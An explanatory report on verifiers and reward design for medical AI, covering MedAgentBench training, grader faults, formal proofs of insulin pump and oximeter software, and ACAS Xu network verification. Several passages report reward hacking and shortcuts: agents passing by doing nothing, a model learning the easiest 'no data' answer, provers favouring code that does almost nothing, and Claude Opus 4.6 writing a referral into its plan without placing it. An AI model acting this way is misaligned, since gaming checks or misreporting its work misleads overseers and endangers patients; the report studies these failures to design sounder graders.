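| Term | Value | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | +1.0 | The grader accepts the whole task |
| Partial credit | +0.10 or +0.25 | The order has the right type and structure |
| Unneeded order | −0.15 | The agent places an order when none is needed |
| Skipped work | −0.20 | The agent ends the task without using any tool |

Without partial credit, a model that has never placed a perfect order would get no reward for coming close. But partial credit alone would teach the model to order something for every patient, since any well-formed order would earn a little. The penalty for unneeded orders discourages this. The model earns at least 1.0 for correctly ordering potassium for the patient whose level is 2.8, and loses 0.15 for ordering it for someone whose level is 4.2.

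The penalty for skipped work makes the agent check the record before it decides. If the reward terms are added together, an agent that reads a potassium of 4.2 and stops earns 1.0, while one that stops without checking earns 0.8. An agent that never checks the record would average 0.089 − 0.20, or about −0.11, on the repaired tasks. On the original mix of tasks, it would have averaged 0.417 − 0.20, or about +0.22, so the penalty would not have been enough without the change in the tasks.

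In the new mix, tasks that require action instead outnumber the rest by ten to one, so a model gets little practice at holding back. Mantravadi and colleagues did not measure how often their trained models acted when they shouldn't have.

### What the small model learned

The team trained on 401 of the repaired tasks and kept 107 for testing. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, with four attempts at each task, and another to imitate demonstrations. A program that was given each rule in advance produced the demonstrations by reading the patient's record and writing out every step. The verifier accepted 354 of the program's 401 attempts.

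| Training | Passed on one attempt | Passed at least once in four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 21.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 18.2% | 23.5% |
| Demonstrations | 34.1% | 44.9% |

Reinforcement learning added 1.6 points, or fewer than two tasks out of 107. Most of the gain came from one task type, averaging a patient's blood sugar readings, where the pass rate rose from 8.3% to 29.2%. The model had learned that this server stores the readings under "GLU" rather than "CBG".

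The main obstacle was that the untrained model never passed 10 of the 19 task types in the test. In about a fifth of the groups of attempts, every attempt received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those groups under GRPO.

Potassium replacement was one of those ten types. Mantravadi and colleagues classify it as suited to reinforcement learning because the reward changes with the patient's potassium level. But the model passed none of its potassium tests before or after training. Partial credit was evidently not enough for it to learn to write a complete order.

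Demonstrations worked better, but the model that imitated them passed far fewer tasks than the program that wrote them, which passed 88%. The program worked on the training tasks and the model on new ones, but the rules were the same. Ordinary software can carry out a protocol written this exactly. A language model is more useful when instructions vary or the facts are in free text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions in both versions are more explicit than the ones doctors write.

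Mantravadi and colleagues recommend using demonstrations first and reinforcement learning afterwards. They have not yet tested the combination.

### Codes that trial and error cannot find

Part of the gap between the two methods comes from codes. An order for intravenous magnesium, for example, must carry the product code 0338-1715-40. A model that hasn't learned this code has to guess a ten-digit number, and a guess that is one digit off earns the same reward as any other wrong guess, so the model can't use the reward to get closer.

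The model could find the blood sugar code by trial and error, because there were only a few plausible labels and a search under the right one returned usable readings. Placing an order with the wrong product code doesn't reveal the mistake in this way. A demonstration solves the problem immediately because it contains the right code.

The paper's other main example, naloxone, is less convincing. Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses, and the task is to order it for patients on opioids who don't have it. During training the model kept submitting plausible codes for things like "emergency treatment", and its pass rate fell from 20.8% to 16.7%. With six test tasks and four attempts at each, that is a drop from five passes to four. According to the text, leading models score 0% on this task, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score 100% in the paper's results table. The code listed for naloxone is also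 the same as the one listed for an orthopaedic referral, which looks like a mistake.

The magnesium results hold up better. On 14 tasks that required it, five of six leading models scored 0% and GPT-4o scored 21%.

Hospitals don't need their agents to memorize product codes. The instructions for Chen and colleagues' flu vaccine task include the code, and a working record system could offer a searchable list of drugs. With either approach, training could focus on whether the patient needs the drug.

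### Leading models, and correct work that failed

Splitting the scores by whether a task required action shows differences that the overall figure hides:

| Model | All 508 tasks | Action required | No action required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.1% | 76.5% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.2% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 62.2% | 61.3% | 71.1% |
| Mistral Large | 50.4% | 49.0% | 64.4% |
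| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.6% | 23.8% | 66.7% |
| Doing nothing | 8.9% | 0% | 100% |

The overall scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o are less than five points apart, but GPT-4o failed 14 of the 45 tasks that needed no action, while GPT-5.5 failed three. For a hospital worried about unnecessary drugs, that difference probably matters more than the overall scores, although 45 tasks is a small sample.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's score is a poor measure of its clinical ability, because the test software rejected 443 of its 554 responses for their format. On potassium replacement, where the software accepted most of the model's responses, Sonnet scored 97%, as did GPT-5.5, while GPT-4o scored 47%.

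The results in this table also can't be compared with the small model's, because the models issued commands in different formats. The leading models wrote theirs as plain text, as the original test requires, while Qwen3-8B used a standard tool-calling interface. When the team ran GPT-5.5 through the tool-calling interface, it passed only about 16% of the training tasks, roughly what the untrained small model scored on the test.

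Several other false fails came from the grader. In one task, the agent must report a patient's average heart rate over the past 6 and 12 hours. When there were no readings, Chen and colleagues' agent returned −1, the code for missing data. The grader required −1 twice, once for each period, and marked the answer wrong. Mantravadi and colleagues added this requirement to the instructions, yet all six models scored 0% on all 30 heart rate tasks, so something may still be wrong with the grader or the instructions.

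Another fault made the grader's results depend on the date it was run. A task about kidney cancer requires a new CT scan if the last one is more than three months old. The records are set in November 2023, but the grader calculated the scan's age from today's date. By 2025 it had misclassified four of the 30 tasks as needing a scan, so an agent that correctly did not order one would fail. The repaired grader always calculates the scan's age from 13 November 2023.

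Chen and colleagues also limited their agent's searches to 200 results to save money, while the grader could read up to 5,000. Some answers marked wrong may therefore have been correct for the part of the record the agent could see.

Much of the difference between low and high scores seems to come from knowing these local rules. In *GRASP*, Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) raised the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, from 40.6% to 88.8% on the original MedAgentBench without retraining the model. A language model wrote short instructions based on the agent's failures. The system kept an instruction only if it fixed more test cases than it broke and caused no extra failures among cases that had passed before. When the team accepted one new instruction after each batch without testing it, the score was 40.1%, no better than with no instructions.

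Instructions learned this way also helped on unfamiliar task types, raising the score from 8.7% to 56.3%. Moll and colleagues note that these tests measure whether an agent follows procedure reliably, not whether its care is clinically correct or patients do better.

### Answering questions instead of placing orders

Reinforcement learning worked far better for an agent that only reads the record. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) has 2,931 questions from clinicians about real hospital patients. Knorr, Müller and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, the same small model as in the MedAgentBench study, on these questions (*Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, 2026). Its accuracy rose from 19.7% to 77%. GLM-5, which is almost a hundred times larger but had no such training, scored 59%.

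Their agent could fetch a patient's resources and write Python code to sort or count them. The reward was 1 if the answer had the right format and matched the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. A larger language model judged whether the answers matched. It agreed with a physician on 96.2% of 424 answers, and the physician considered about 3% of the answers it accepted to be wrong.

This training also began with a shortcut. About a quarter of the test questions are about something that isn't in the record, so the correct answer is that there is none. The model first learned to give that answer because it was the easiest way to get a reward. Later it learned to answer the questions that required reading the data, and lost a little accuracy on the questions about missing information.

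It probably got past the shortcut because it had more successes to learn from. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered 47.2% of the questions correctly at least once in five attempts, but it passed only 21.4% of MedAgentBench tasks at least once in four. A judge that accepts different wording is also less strict than a grader that checks every field of an order. Knorr and colleagues also trained for much longer, for thousands of steps rather than 89. Their model's accuracy was 62% to 64% until they left out questions where all eight attempts had earned the same reward, which raised it to 77%.

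The agent still had trouble with some links in the record. A prescription may identify its drug only by reference to a separate Medication resource, and the agent did not always follow the reference. A clinician can check the resulting answer before acting on it, but an order placed automatically may reach the patient before anyone checks it.

### What longer tasks need from a grader

Most MedAgentBench tasks take only a few steps. PhysicianBench, by Liu and colleagues, has 100 tasks based on real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. The tasks take an average of 27 tool calls each. The agent has to find the relevant facts, reach a conclusion, place orders and write a note, and the benchmark's 670 checkpoints grade these stages separately.

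GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46% of the tasks on a single attempt, with an estimated 28% chance of completing a task three times in a row. A task counts as complete only if every checkpoint passes, and tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average. If the checkpoints were independent, a pass rate of about 89% on each would give the 46% completion rate.

Grader errors add up in the same way. If the grader wrongly failed 2% of correct work at each checkpoint, an agent that did everything right would still fail about 13% of tasks with seven checkpoints (1 − 0.98^7). Longer tasks therefore need a more accurate grader, and separate results for each checkpoint so that someone can find the mistake.

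A grader also has to look at the record itself. At the ordering stage, agents most often failed by writing the correct action in the note but never placing the order. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was managing a 69-year-old woman with underactive adrenal glands. It wrote in its plan that she needed an urgent cardiology referral but never created one, so someone reading the note would think the referral was on its way.

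PhysicianBench catches this by searching the record for orders created during the task, which also keeps it from crediting the agent with a prescription that was already there. MedAgentBench's grader checks the command the agent sent, not the resulting record. *FHIR-AgentEval* (Mokssit, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) checks both the agent's reply and the resulting record in 43 tasks on appointments and genetic testing, and resets the server each time.

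The worse error in the woman's case was that the agent misread which type of adrenal disease she had and recommended fludrocortisone, which she did not need and which could have raised her blood pressure. Checking for the referral would not have caught this error. Half of all failed checkpoints involved this kind of clinical reasoning.

### A rule that reads only potassium

Even the simple potassium task leaves out much of what a clinician would consider. *Don't stop the heart* criticizes MedAgentBench for testing potassium dosing with a single rule and describes a harder test of 20 cases written by clinicians. GPT-5-chat gave appropriate recommendations 45% of the time, or 65% with the clinicians' dosing guide, and expressed high confidence in every answer.

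A fuller test is harder to grade, though. When 54 other clinicians reviewed the cases, they agreed with the guide's recommendations only 66.8% of the time. MedAgentBench avoids such disagreements by using a rule that gives one answer for each potassium level.

That rule can miss the danger of giving potassium to someone with kidney failure. In an invented example, a man with failing kidneys has a potassium of 3.1 and a creatinine of 4.0, several times the normal level. MedAgentBench's formula gives a dose of (3.5 − 3.1) / 0.1 × 10, or 40 mEq. His kidneys cannot clear any excess as healthy ones would, so the dose could raise his potassium enough to stop his heart.

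Neither the task's instruction nor its dose formula mentions kidney function. The grader calculates a 40 mEq dose from the patient's potassium and checks that the order has the right drug, dose and follow-up test. An agent that places this order passes, but one that notices the creatinine and asks a doctor first fails because it hasn't placed an order.

Houston Methodist's protocol also calls for 40 mEq at a potassium of 3.1, but it applies only to patients with recent laboratory results and a creatinine below 1.5. This man does not qualify, so someone has to decide what is safe for him.

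A grader could easily include that condition, and it would then catch this patient. The grader would still accept replacement for the 80-year-old woman from the section on clinical calculators. Her creatinine is 1.25, under the limit, but because of her age and weight her estimated clearance is only 34 mL/min.

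## Insulin and infusion pump software proved against a specification

The verifiers described so far check one output at a time, such as a dose, an exam answer or an order. When the output is a program, it may run thousands of times on inputs that nobody tested. Formal verification proves mathematically that the program meets its specification on every input the specification covers.

Insulin pump software is an obvious candidate for proof against a specification. A pump delivers insulin under the skin all day, with larger doses (boluses) at meals or when blood sugar is high. Too much insulin can make a person's blood sugar fall so low that they lose consciousness or die. Chen, Lawford and colleagues report in *Insulin Pump Software Certification* that the FDA received nearly 17,000 reports of adverse events with insulin pumps from October 2006 to September 2009. Of these, 310 involved a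 death. In 41 of the deaths, the person's blood sugar was too high or too low, which suggests that the pump may not have been working properly.

### From a rule in English to a proof

Suppose a pump has a setting for the largest bolus it may give. The rule in English is "no bolus exceeds the set maximum". To make the rule precise, let r be the bolus the user requests, m the maximum, and d(r, m) the amount the program tells the motor to deliver, all in units of insulin. The formal property is:

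for every r ≥ 0 and m ≥ 0, d(r, m) ≤ m

A simple program delivers the requested amount r if it is no more than the maximum m, and otherwise delivers 0 and shows a warning. We can prove that the program never delivers more than m by checking two cases. If r ≤ m, it delivers r, which is no more than m. If r > m, it delivers 0, which is also no more than m because m is never negative. These cases cover every request and every maximum, so we can establish the property without running the program.

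Proofs about real programs are much longer, so people write them in a language that a computer can check. A small program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writing a proof makes up nonsense, because the checker will reject the proof and the model has to try again.

Nobody needs to read the proof either. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks the proof. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and two versions are unlikely to have the same bug.

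A proof checker is therefore a very good source of reward in training. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz describes AI systems learning to write better Lean by trial and error. A model has almost no chance of earning the reward with a faulty argument, but it can with a sound proof of a claim too weak to be useful.

The property above is too weak in just this way. A pump that never delivers any insulin satisfies it, because 0 is never more than m, and a person with type 1 diabetes would die without insulin. (The hospital agent that passed tasks by doing nothing benefited from the same kind of gap.) A second property closes it:

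if r ≤ m, then d(r, m) = r

Even together, the two properties cover only single boluses. If the maximum is 10 units, two 10-unit boluses given a minute apart satisfy both. A third property could limit the total over some period, but choosing the period and the limit is a medical decision.

### Testing, model checking and theorem proving

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and checking the results. If the pump accepts requests and maximums from 0 to 30 units in steps of 0.05, each has 601 possible values, which makes 361,201 combinations. A computer could try them all, but what a pump does also depends on what has already happened to it. There are about 6 × 10^27 possible sequences of ten requests (601^10), which is far too many to test, even before adding alarms or a low battery.

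In model checking, a program explores every state that a simplified model of the device can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule, such as "the motor never runs while the air-in-line alarm is on". If it finds one, it lists the steps that led there, which makes the fault easy to reproduce. The number of states grows quickly as the model becomes more detailed, and the check misses faults in anything the model leaves out.

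Theorem proving uses general arguments, like the two cases above, so it works the same way whether the pump accepts 601 values or a billion. The difficulty is finding the argument, which until recently took experts years. AI has changed this more than anything else in the field.

According to the FDA page on infusion pump software research, pump software can exceed 100,000 lines of code, and testing it comprehensively is beyond the state of the art for all but the simplest systems. Realistic tests also need a finished prototype, which usually arrives late in development. The agency therefore encouraged manufacturers to build and verify a model first, then prove that the software conforms to it. It also promoted static analysis, in which a program checks the code for known kinds of error without running it. One such error is the buffer overflow, where software writes past the end of its reserved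 memory and may overwrite data that another part of the device needs.

### What real pump requirements look like

The FDA started the Generic Infusion Pump project with the University of Pennsylvania and a Fraunhofer centre in Maryland. The project produces safety models and reference specifications that manufacturers can adapt. Its sample hazard analysis covers a pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief.

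Chen, Lawford and colleagues give similar requirements for an insulin pump. For example, the controller must never deadlock, meaning that no two parts of the software may wait for each other forever, and air bubbles must not form in the insulin. Only the first is purely about software. A program can at most react to a sensor, so the formal version of the second would be something like "if the sensor detects a bubble above size b, the motor stops within t seconds". Someone has to choose b and t, and the sensor has to work.

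*Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (Jean, 2025) adapts the generic model to a real device, the T34 syringe driver. Nurses use the T34 to give drugs slowly over 24 hours, often to people who are dying and can no longer swallow. Jean built a prototype in SPARK Ada, a programming language with automatic provers. One requirement is that the pump must not accept more than 22 ml with a 30 ml syringe.

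The T34's screen is harder to specify. After a nurse fits a syringe, the screen shows "Check Syringe" on one line and "Loaded Correctly" on the next. Jean points out that an inexperienced user may read the first line as an instruction. Even with a proof that the message appears exactly when the sensors detect a syringe, the nurse could still misread it.

However, formal methods can find faults in a user interface. Jean describes earlier research in which a model derived from the source code of real pumps revealed design problems in several manufacturers' devices. According to Jean, manufacturers rarely use such methods because some companies keep their designs secret and few working versions of the generic models exist.

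### The missing decimal point

Suppose a woman with slightly high blood sugar, 180 mg/dL, wants 0.5 units of insulin, but the pump's app records 5. Her maximum is 10. The pump delivers exactly 5 units, which is what the app requested and is below the maximum, so both properties hold. If one unit lowers her blood sugar by 50 mg/dL, she has taken enough insulin to lower it by 250 instead of the 25 she expected, and she could be in serious danger within a few hours.

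This happened with the Omnipod 5, a tubeless insulin pump, one version of which takes commands from an Android phone. If a user changed a bolus to less than one unit and typed the decimal point first, the app ignored the point. Some of the examples in the table come from FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* and the others from Insulet's *Medical Device Correction* (2023). The last column assumes a maximum of 10 units.

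| What the user typed | What the user wanted | What the app could show | Within a maximum of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| .2 | 0.2 units | 2 units | Yes |
| .3 | 0.3 units | 3 units | Yes |
| .20 | 0.2 units | 20 units | No |

Insulet, the manufacturer, started the recall on 7 November 2023, wrote to users on 30 November and released a corrected version on 7 December. The recall covered 28,919 devices in the United States. The FDA put it in Class I, the most serious category, and lists two reported injuries and no deaths.

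A maximum of 10 would have stopped the hundredfold error in the last row but none of the tenfold errors, since a single digit can't exceed 9. Insulet told users to check the confirmation screen because the system always delivers the amount shown there, which means the second property held. Neither notice mentions a formal proof, so the recall is evidence of what these two properties miss rather than of a failed proof.

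A property that catches the fault has to start earlier, at the entry box:

for every text t that the box accepts, the recorded dose equals the number that t stands for

An attempt to prove this would fail on ".2", even if nobody on the team had thought of leaving out the zero. That is an advantage over testing, which would miss the error if the testers always typed "0.2". Refusing any entry that starts with a decimal point would also work, though it is a cruder rule. Safety guidelines already tell staff to write 0.5 mg and never .5 mg, and the T34 displays its rates with the leading zero.

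The iPhone version later had two faults of its own. According to the FDA record, Insulet warned users in May 2025 that the app did not recognize a decimal comma, so a phone with the wrong regional settings could turn 0.1 units into 1. Checking the entry-box property would catch this fault too, provided the property defined "0,1" as 0.1.

The other fault is harder to catch with a specification. If a user held down an entry field to magnify it while pressing a number, the digit appeared twice, so a request for 5 units became 55 (FDA lists this as a separate recall). The entry-box property still holds, because "55" does stand for 55. To catch the error, the specification would have to start from what the user pressed.

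A maximum of 10 units happens to block every single-digit bolus entered with its digit repeated, because the smallest is 11 units. It doesn't protect the settings from the same error. If a user needs one unit for every 8 grams of carbohydrate, a 60-gram meal requires 7.5 units, but if the ratio is entered as 88, the calculator would suggest about 0.7 units.

### Code that AI wrote and proved for a medical device

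The clearest recent result on medical devices concerns a pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures blood oxygen. In *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation*, Samplawski and Cobb (2026) wanted to connect one to the computers in a mobile care vehicle without needing a programmer. The oximeter sends its readings in its own format, but the vehicle's system needs them in FHIR, the health record format that the hospital agents used.

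Language models from the GPT family write a translation program, and the theorem prover PVS tries to verify it. A program scores 1 if the proof succeeds and 0 if it fails. Earlier attempts and their scores go into the next prompt, and the cycle repeats for 20 rounds. A separate tool then converts the verified program into C code that the vehicle can run.

All ten runs produced a verified program, although only 37.4% of the individual attempts passed. On average, the first success took 10 minutes and cost 18 cents.

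However, the theorem proves only that the output follows the FHIR format whenever the oximeter's data follow the input format. Samplawski and Cobb report that all ten runs arrived at essentially the same program, and conclude that the requirements allow only one valid translation. But the output format accepts any number as the oxygen reading, so a program that ignored the oximeter and reported 98% for every patient would also satisfy the theorem.

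Their published example shows some of the consequences:

- The oximeter can send 127 in place of a reading, presumably as a code for missing data, and the program copies it into the record as 127%.
- The program ignores the oximeter's own indicators for whether the reading is valid and whether a finger is present.
- Every reading goes to a patient called "example" with a date in 1970. The oximeter sends neither a name nor a time, so another part of the system would have to supply them.

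The input format is also too narrow. Apart from the special codes, it allows only oxygen readings from 88 to 100 and pulse rates from 59 to 82, ranges that appear to come from a sample of healthy readings. A patient with 84% oxygen and a pulse of 120 is outside both, so the theorem does not apply to the patients who most need an accurate record. The program would probably still copy the 84 correctly, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

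Most of this would be easy to fix. The specification could require the output to equal the oximeter's reading when the reading is valid and to be blank otherwise. The models would have had to prove a slightly harder theorem, but at 18 cents per success, the added cost would have been easily affordable.

### Proofs about general software

The larger results concern ordinary software, and none involved a medical device. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on CLEVER, a set of programming problems in Lean. When Claude had a correct specification, it wrote a program and proved it correct for 87.5% of the problems. When it had to write the specification too, 98.8% of its specifications were arguably valid. CLEVER's scoring, which compares each specification with a stored one, accepted 81.3% on the error-free part of the benchmark. Some of the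 rejected specifications may be good but written differently from the stored ones.

In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used Claude Code to verify harder programs: 37 published algorithms, mostly for analysing networks. They wrote more than 74,000 lines in Dafny, a language with a built-in prover. Going from the first written description to a complete proof took between 1 and 123 days, including long periods when nobody was working on the algorithm. The largest, which tests whether a network stays connected after losing any two points, took 14 days and 9,731 lines. As far as the team knows, nobody had produced a machine-checked proof of it before.

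A person reviewed each specification before the proof work began. The software then locked the specification and every definition it relied on, so that Claude could not make the task easier by changing a definition. People also stepped in when a proof was stuck, for example by suggesting a different strategy.

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, reported proofs for parts of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method avoids writing specifications by hand by using fuzz harnesses, small test programs that feed a library random data to see if it crashes. Many libraries already include them. The system turns each harness into a theorem that the program doesn't crash on any input below 64 megabytes. Claude then writes the proof, and a checker called Rocq verifies it.

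The project covered 239 of these harnesses. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and almost nobody has to read them. By comparison, experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system core that had taken two person-years to build. The project also uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes and that random testing would almost never find.

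When Claude finds a bug, it repairs the library and proves the repaired version. This makes reward hacking possible, because the easiest program to prove safe is one that does almost nothing. The system therefore penalizes changes to the code and gives extra credit for proving which inputs a change affects. It also logs every change for review.

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz harness is a poor specification. Their example is a library that reads data in chunks. The harness opens the data, reads once and closes it, and a correct proof shows that this never crashes. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block runs 16 bytes past the end. The proof doesn't cover this bug, which any ordinary user could trigger, because the harness never reads twice. The example of the two 10-unit boluses showed the same kind of gap.

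Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the verified libraries and found that the harnesses used an average of 22.1% of the functions each library offers. They had AI agents write new harnesses, which people then checked by hand, that try any permitted sequence of calls and cover 89.3% of the functions. Nobody has yet proved the new theorems, which are much harder because the library's state carries over from one call to the next, but ordinary testing with the new harnesses has already found new bugs.

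### Who checks the specification

When a model writes both the specification and the proof, nobody may have closely checked what was proved. In *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (2026), Claude wrote almost 18,000 lines to verify a program for a type of optimization problem. It was good at the proofs, but some of its specifications were weaker than the researchers wanted because their prompts had been ambiguous. They found the problems by reviewing the work in stages, sometimes with help from a second AI agent, and easily got Claude to fix them. They also knew the program well beforehand, whereas a hospital buying a pump would not know its software well.

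Other teams kept people in charge of the specifications. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports 22 theorems about software that unpacks compressed files. Agents worked on the proofs over 1,595 sessions, and people approved every change to the specifications.

Anthropic has measured how much it helps a model to know in advance which rule the software should follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 known bugs, each of which broke such a rule. When Claude Mythos 5 tried to argue informally that the code was correct, it found all 21 bugs if the researchers told it the rule and eight if it had to infer the rule from the code. When it reviewed the code directly without being told the rule, it found 11, and the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Models are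 getting better at inferring rules, although some of them also remembered older bugs from training.

Programmers could in principle recover these rules from the code, but much of what a pump must do isn't in its code. For example, a dosing program doesn't show that children use the pump, or that some people type ".2" instead of "0.2".

Supporters of AI-written specifications can reply that specifications can be tested and reviewed, and that reviewing one takes far less work than reviewing a proof. The rule for the maximum bolus, for example, is one line long. Wesselink and colleagues test their specifications by running the program on random inputs and checking that every result satisfies the specification. This catches a specification that requires something false but does little to catch one that is too weak, because a correct program satisfies that too.

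A tester can find weak specifications by writing a deliberately wrong program and checking whether it passes. Examples are the pump that never delivers insulin and the oximeter translation that always reports 98%. If the prover accepts either, the specification is missing a requirement. A language model could write hundreds of these programs in an afternoon, but they would only include mistakes that the model, or the person prompting it, could imagine.

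### Sensors, chips and everything below the proof

A proof also depends on assumptions about the world outside the program. The Omnipod 5's bolus calculator can take the user's blood sugar from a sensor on the skin. Suppose the target is 110 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by 50 mg/dL. If the sensor shows 250, the calculator suggests (250 − 110) / 50, or 2.8 units. If the true value is 110, the program has met its specification, but the user gets 2.8 units of insulin they don't need.

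The software also counts the motor's movements and assumes that each one delivers a known amount of insulin. If the tube is blocked, the count is still correct but the patient gets less insulin. A proof that the pump follows its dosing rules does not show that the rules produce good doses. Showing that requires evidence from patients or realistic simulations of them.

Assumptions about the computer itself can also be wrong. For *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents proved that xv6, a small operating system for teaching, never crashes. The proof has about 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of code. The team found 11 bugs in the operating system and one in the formal description of the processor that the proof relied on. If the processor bug had gone unnoticed, the proof would have been about a chip that behaves differently from the real one.

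Their theorems also don't guarantee that every program keeps making progress. A pump that freezes stops giving insulin without breaking any rule about the maximum dose, so pump developers would need a separate proof that a requested bolus eventually arrives, preferably within a set time.

The software that runs a verified program can also have bugs. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a compression program that had a correctness proof in Lean and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. The proof did not cover the runtime. For a pump app, the equivalent is the phone's operating system, including its keyboard and magnifier.

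### What regulators ask for besides verification

The main international standard for medical device software, IEC 62304, sets requirements for manufacturers from planning to maintenance, with more requirements when a fault could kill or seriously injure someone. Chen, Lawford and colleagues explain that it also requires a quality management system and a risk management process that follows ISO 14971. In that process the manufacturer lists what could go wrong. The list should include the missing decimal point, whether or not anyone proves anything about it. The manufacturer then estimates how likely and how severe each hazard is, and shows how the design reduces it.

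IEC 62304 requires a manufacturer that uses software from other companies, which the standard calls software of unknown provenance, to consider how that software could fail and affect the patient. During maintenance, an update to the code can invalidate a proof. An AI that can redo the proof overnight would be very useful, but someone would still need to check whether the old specification suits the new version.

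The standard does not cover validation of the finished device, so even full compliance does not show that the pump suits its users. It also does not require formal proof.

FDA guidance is not legally binding, but manufacturers usually follow it. In its 2023 guidance on device software, the FDA asks companies for a description of the software, its requirements, a risk assessment, test results and a list of known unfixed bugs. It asks for more detail, including the design specification, when a failure could cause death or serious injury. For infusion pumps, the agency also recommends an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the pump is safe.

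A formal proof would be strong evidence for one branch of an assurance case. The branch for the maximum bolus could rest on a theorem, but the one for dose entry needs both the entry-box property and a study in which people with diabetes enter doses on their own phones, in a hurry, with the magnifier on.

Chen, Lawford and colleagues complained in 2013 that the agency gave manufacturers little idea of what evidence would convince it, and that different reviewers might want different evidence. Proofs that are easy to produce could make this worse, because a company can now submit 600,000 lines of proof that no reviewer will read. A reviewer would do better to start with the specification and its assumptions. In the oximeter project, a reader could tell from two pages of format definitions that the guarantee stopped at an oxygen reading of 88%.

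## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

A neural network is a program too, but its behaviour depends on thousands of numbers set during training, and nobody can tell from reading them what it will do. Proofs about neural networks are most advanced in aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn away from a nearby aircraft, called an intruder. An early prototype has been a standard test case for these proofs since 2017.

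### From a table to 45 networks

The developers of ACAS Xu first stored its advice in a lookup table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex* that the table takes more than 2 GB of memory, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks, which together take less than 3 MB, to reproduce the table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the compressed version performed as well as the table in simulation.

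The system has seven inputs. Two of them select the network: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine (5 × 9 = 45). The chosen network receives the other five:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's
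- the aircraft's speed
- the intruder's speed

The network then scores five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

An engineer can check every entry in a table but cannot check a network's inputs one by one, because the network accepts any value within a range, including values between the table's entries. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that these cannot rule out a bad advisory on an input that nobody simulated.

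### A safety property for a head-on approach

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should satisfy. The third is that if an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". The formal version sets bounds on all five inputs:

| Input | Bound | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | Very close |
| Direction of intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | Within about 3.4° of straight ahead |
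| Intruder's heading | At least 3.10 radians | Within about 2.4° of the opposite direction |
| Aircraft's speed | At least 980 feet per second | About 580 knots |
| Intruder's speed | At least 960 feet per second | About 570 knots |

The required output is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

These bounds are narrower than the English sentence. The system measures headings from −π to π, so an intruder with a heading of −3.12 is as close to head-on as one with a heading of 3.12, but the property includes only the second. A proof of the property therefore covers only half of the nearly head-on approaches, although the missing range would be easy to add.

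### How Reluplex searches for a violation

The networks consist of units called ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, in which case the unit is active, or 0 otherwise, in which case it is inactive. Both cases are linear, so once every unit is fixed as active or inactive, the whole network is a set of linear equations. Standard methods can then determine whether any input within the bounds breaks the property.

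A toy network with two units shows how this works. It takes an input x between −1 and 1, its units compute u = max(0, x) and v = max(0, −x), and it outputs u + v. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 1.

| u | v | Possible x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x |
| Active | Active | 0 only | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 only | 0 |

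The output is at most 1 in all four cases, so the property holds for every input, including the infinitely many that nobody tried.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 units and therefore 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. No computer could go through them all. Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, avoids most of them:

1. It takes the input bounds and adds the opposite of the property, in this case that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.
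2. It looks for values that satisfy the linear equations and bounds, temporarily allowing units to break the max(0, x) rule.
3. It repairs the units that break the rule, one at a time.
4. If the same unit has needed five repairs, it splits the problem in two and tries the unit as active and as inactive.
5. It stops when it finds values that satisfy everything, which are a counterexample, or when every branch ends in a contradiction, which proves the property.

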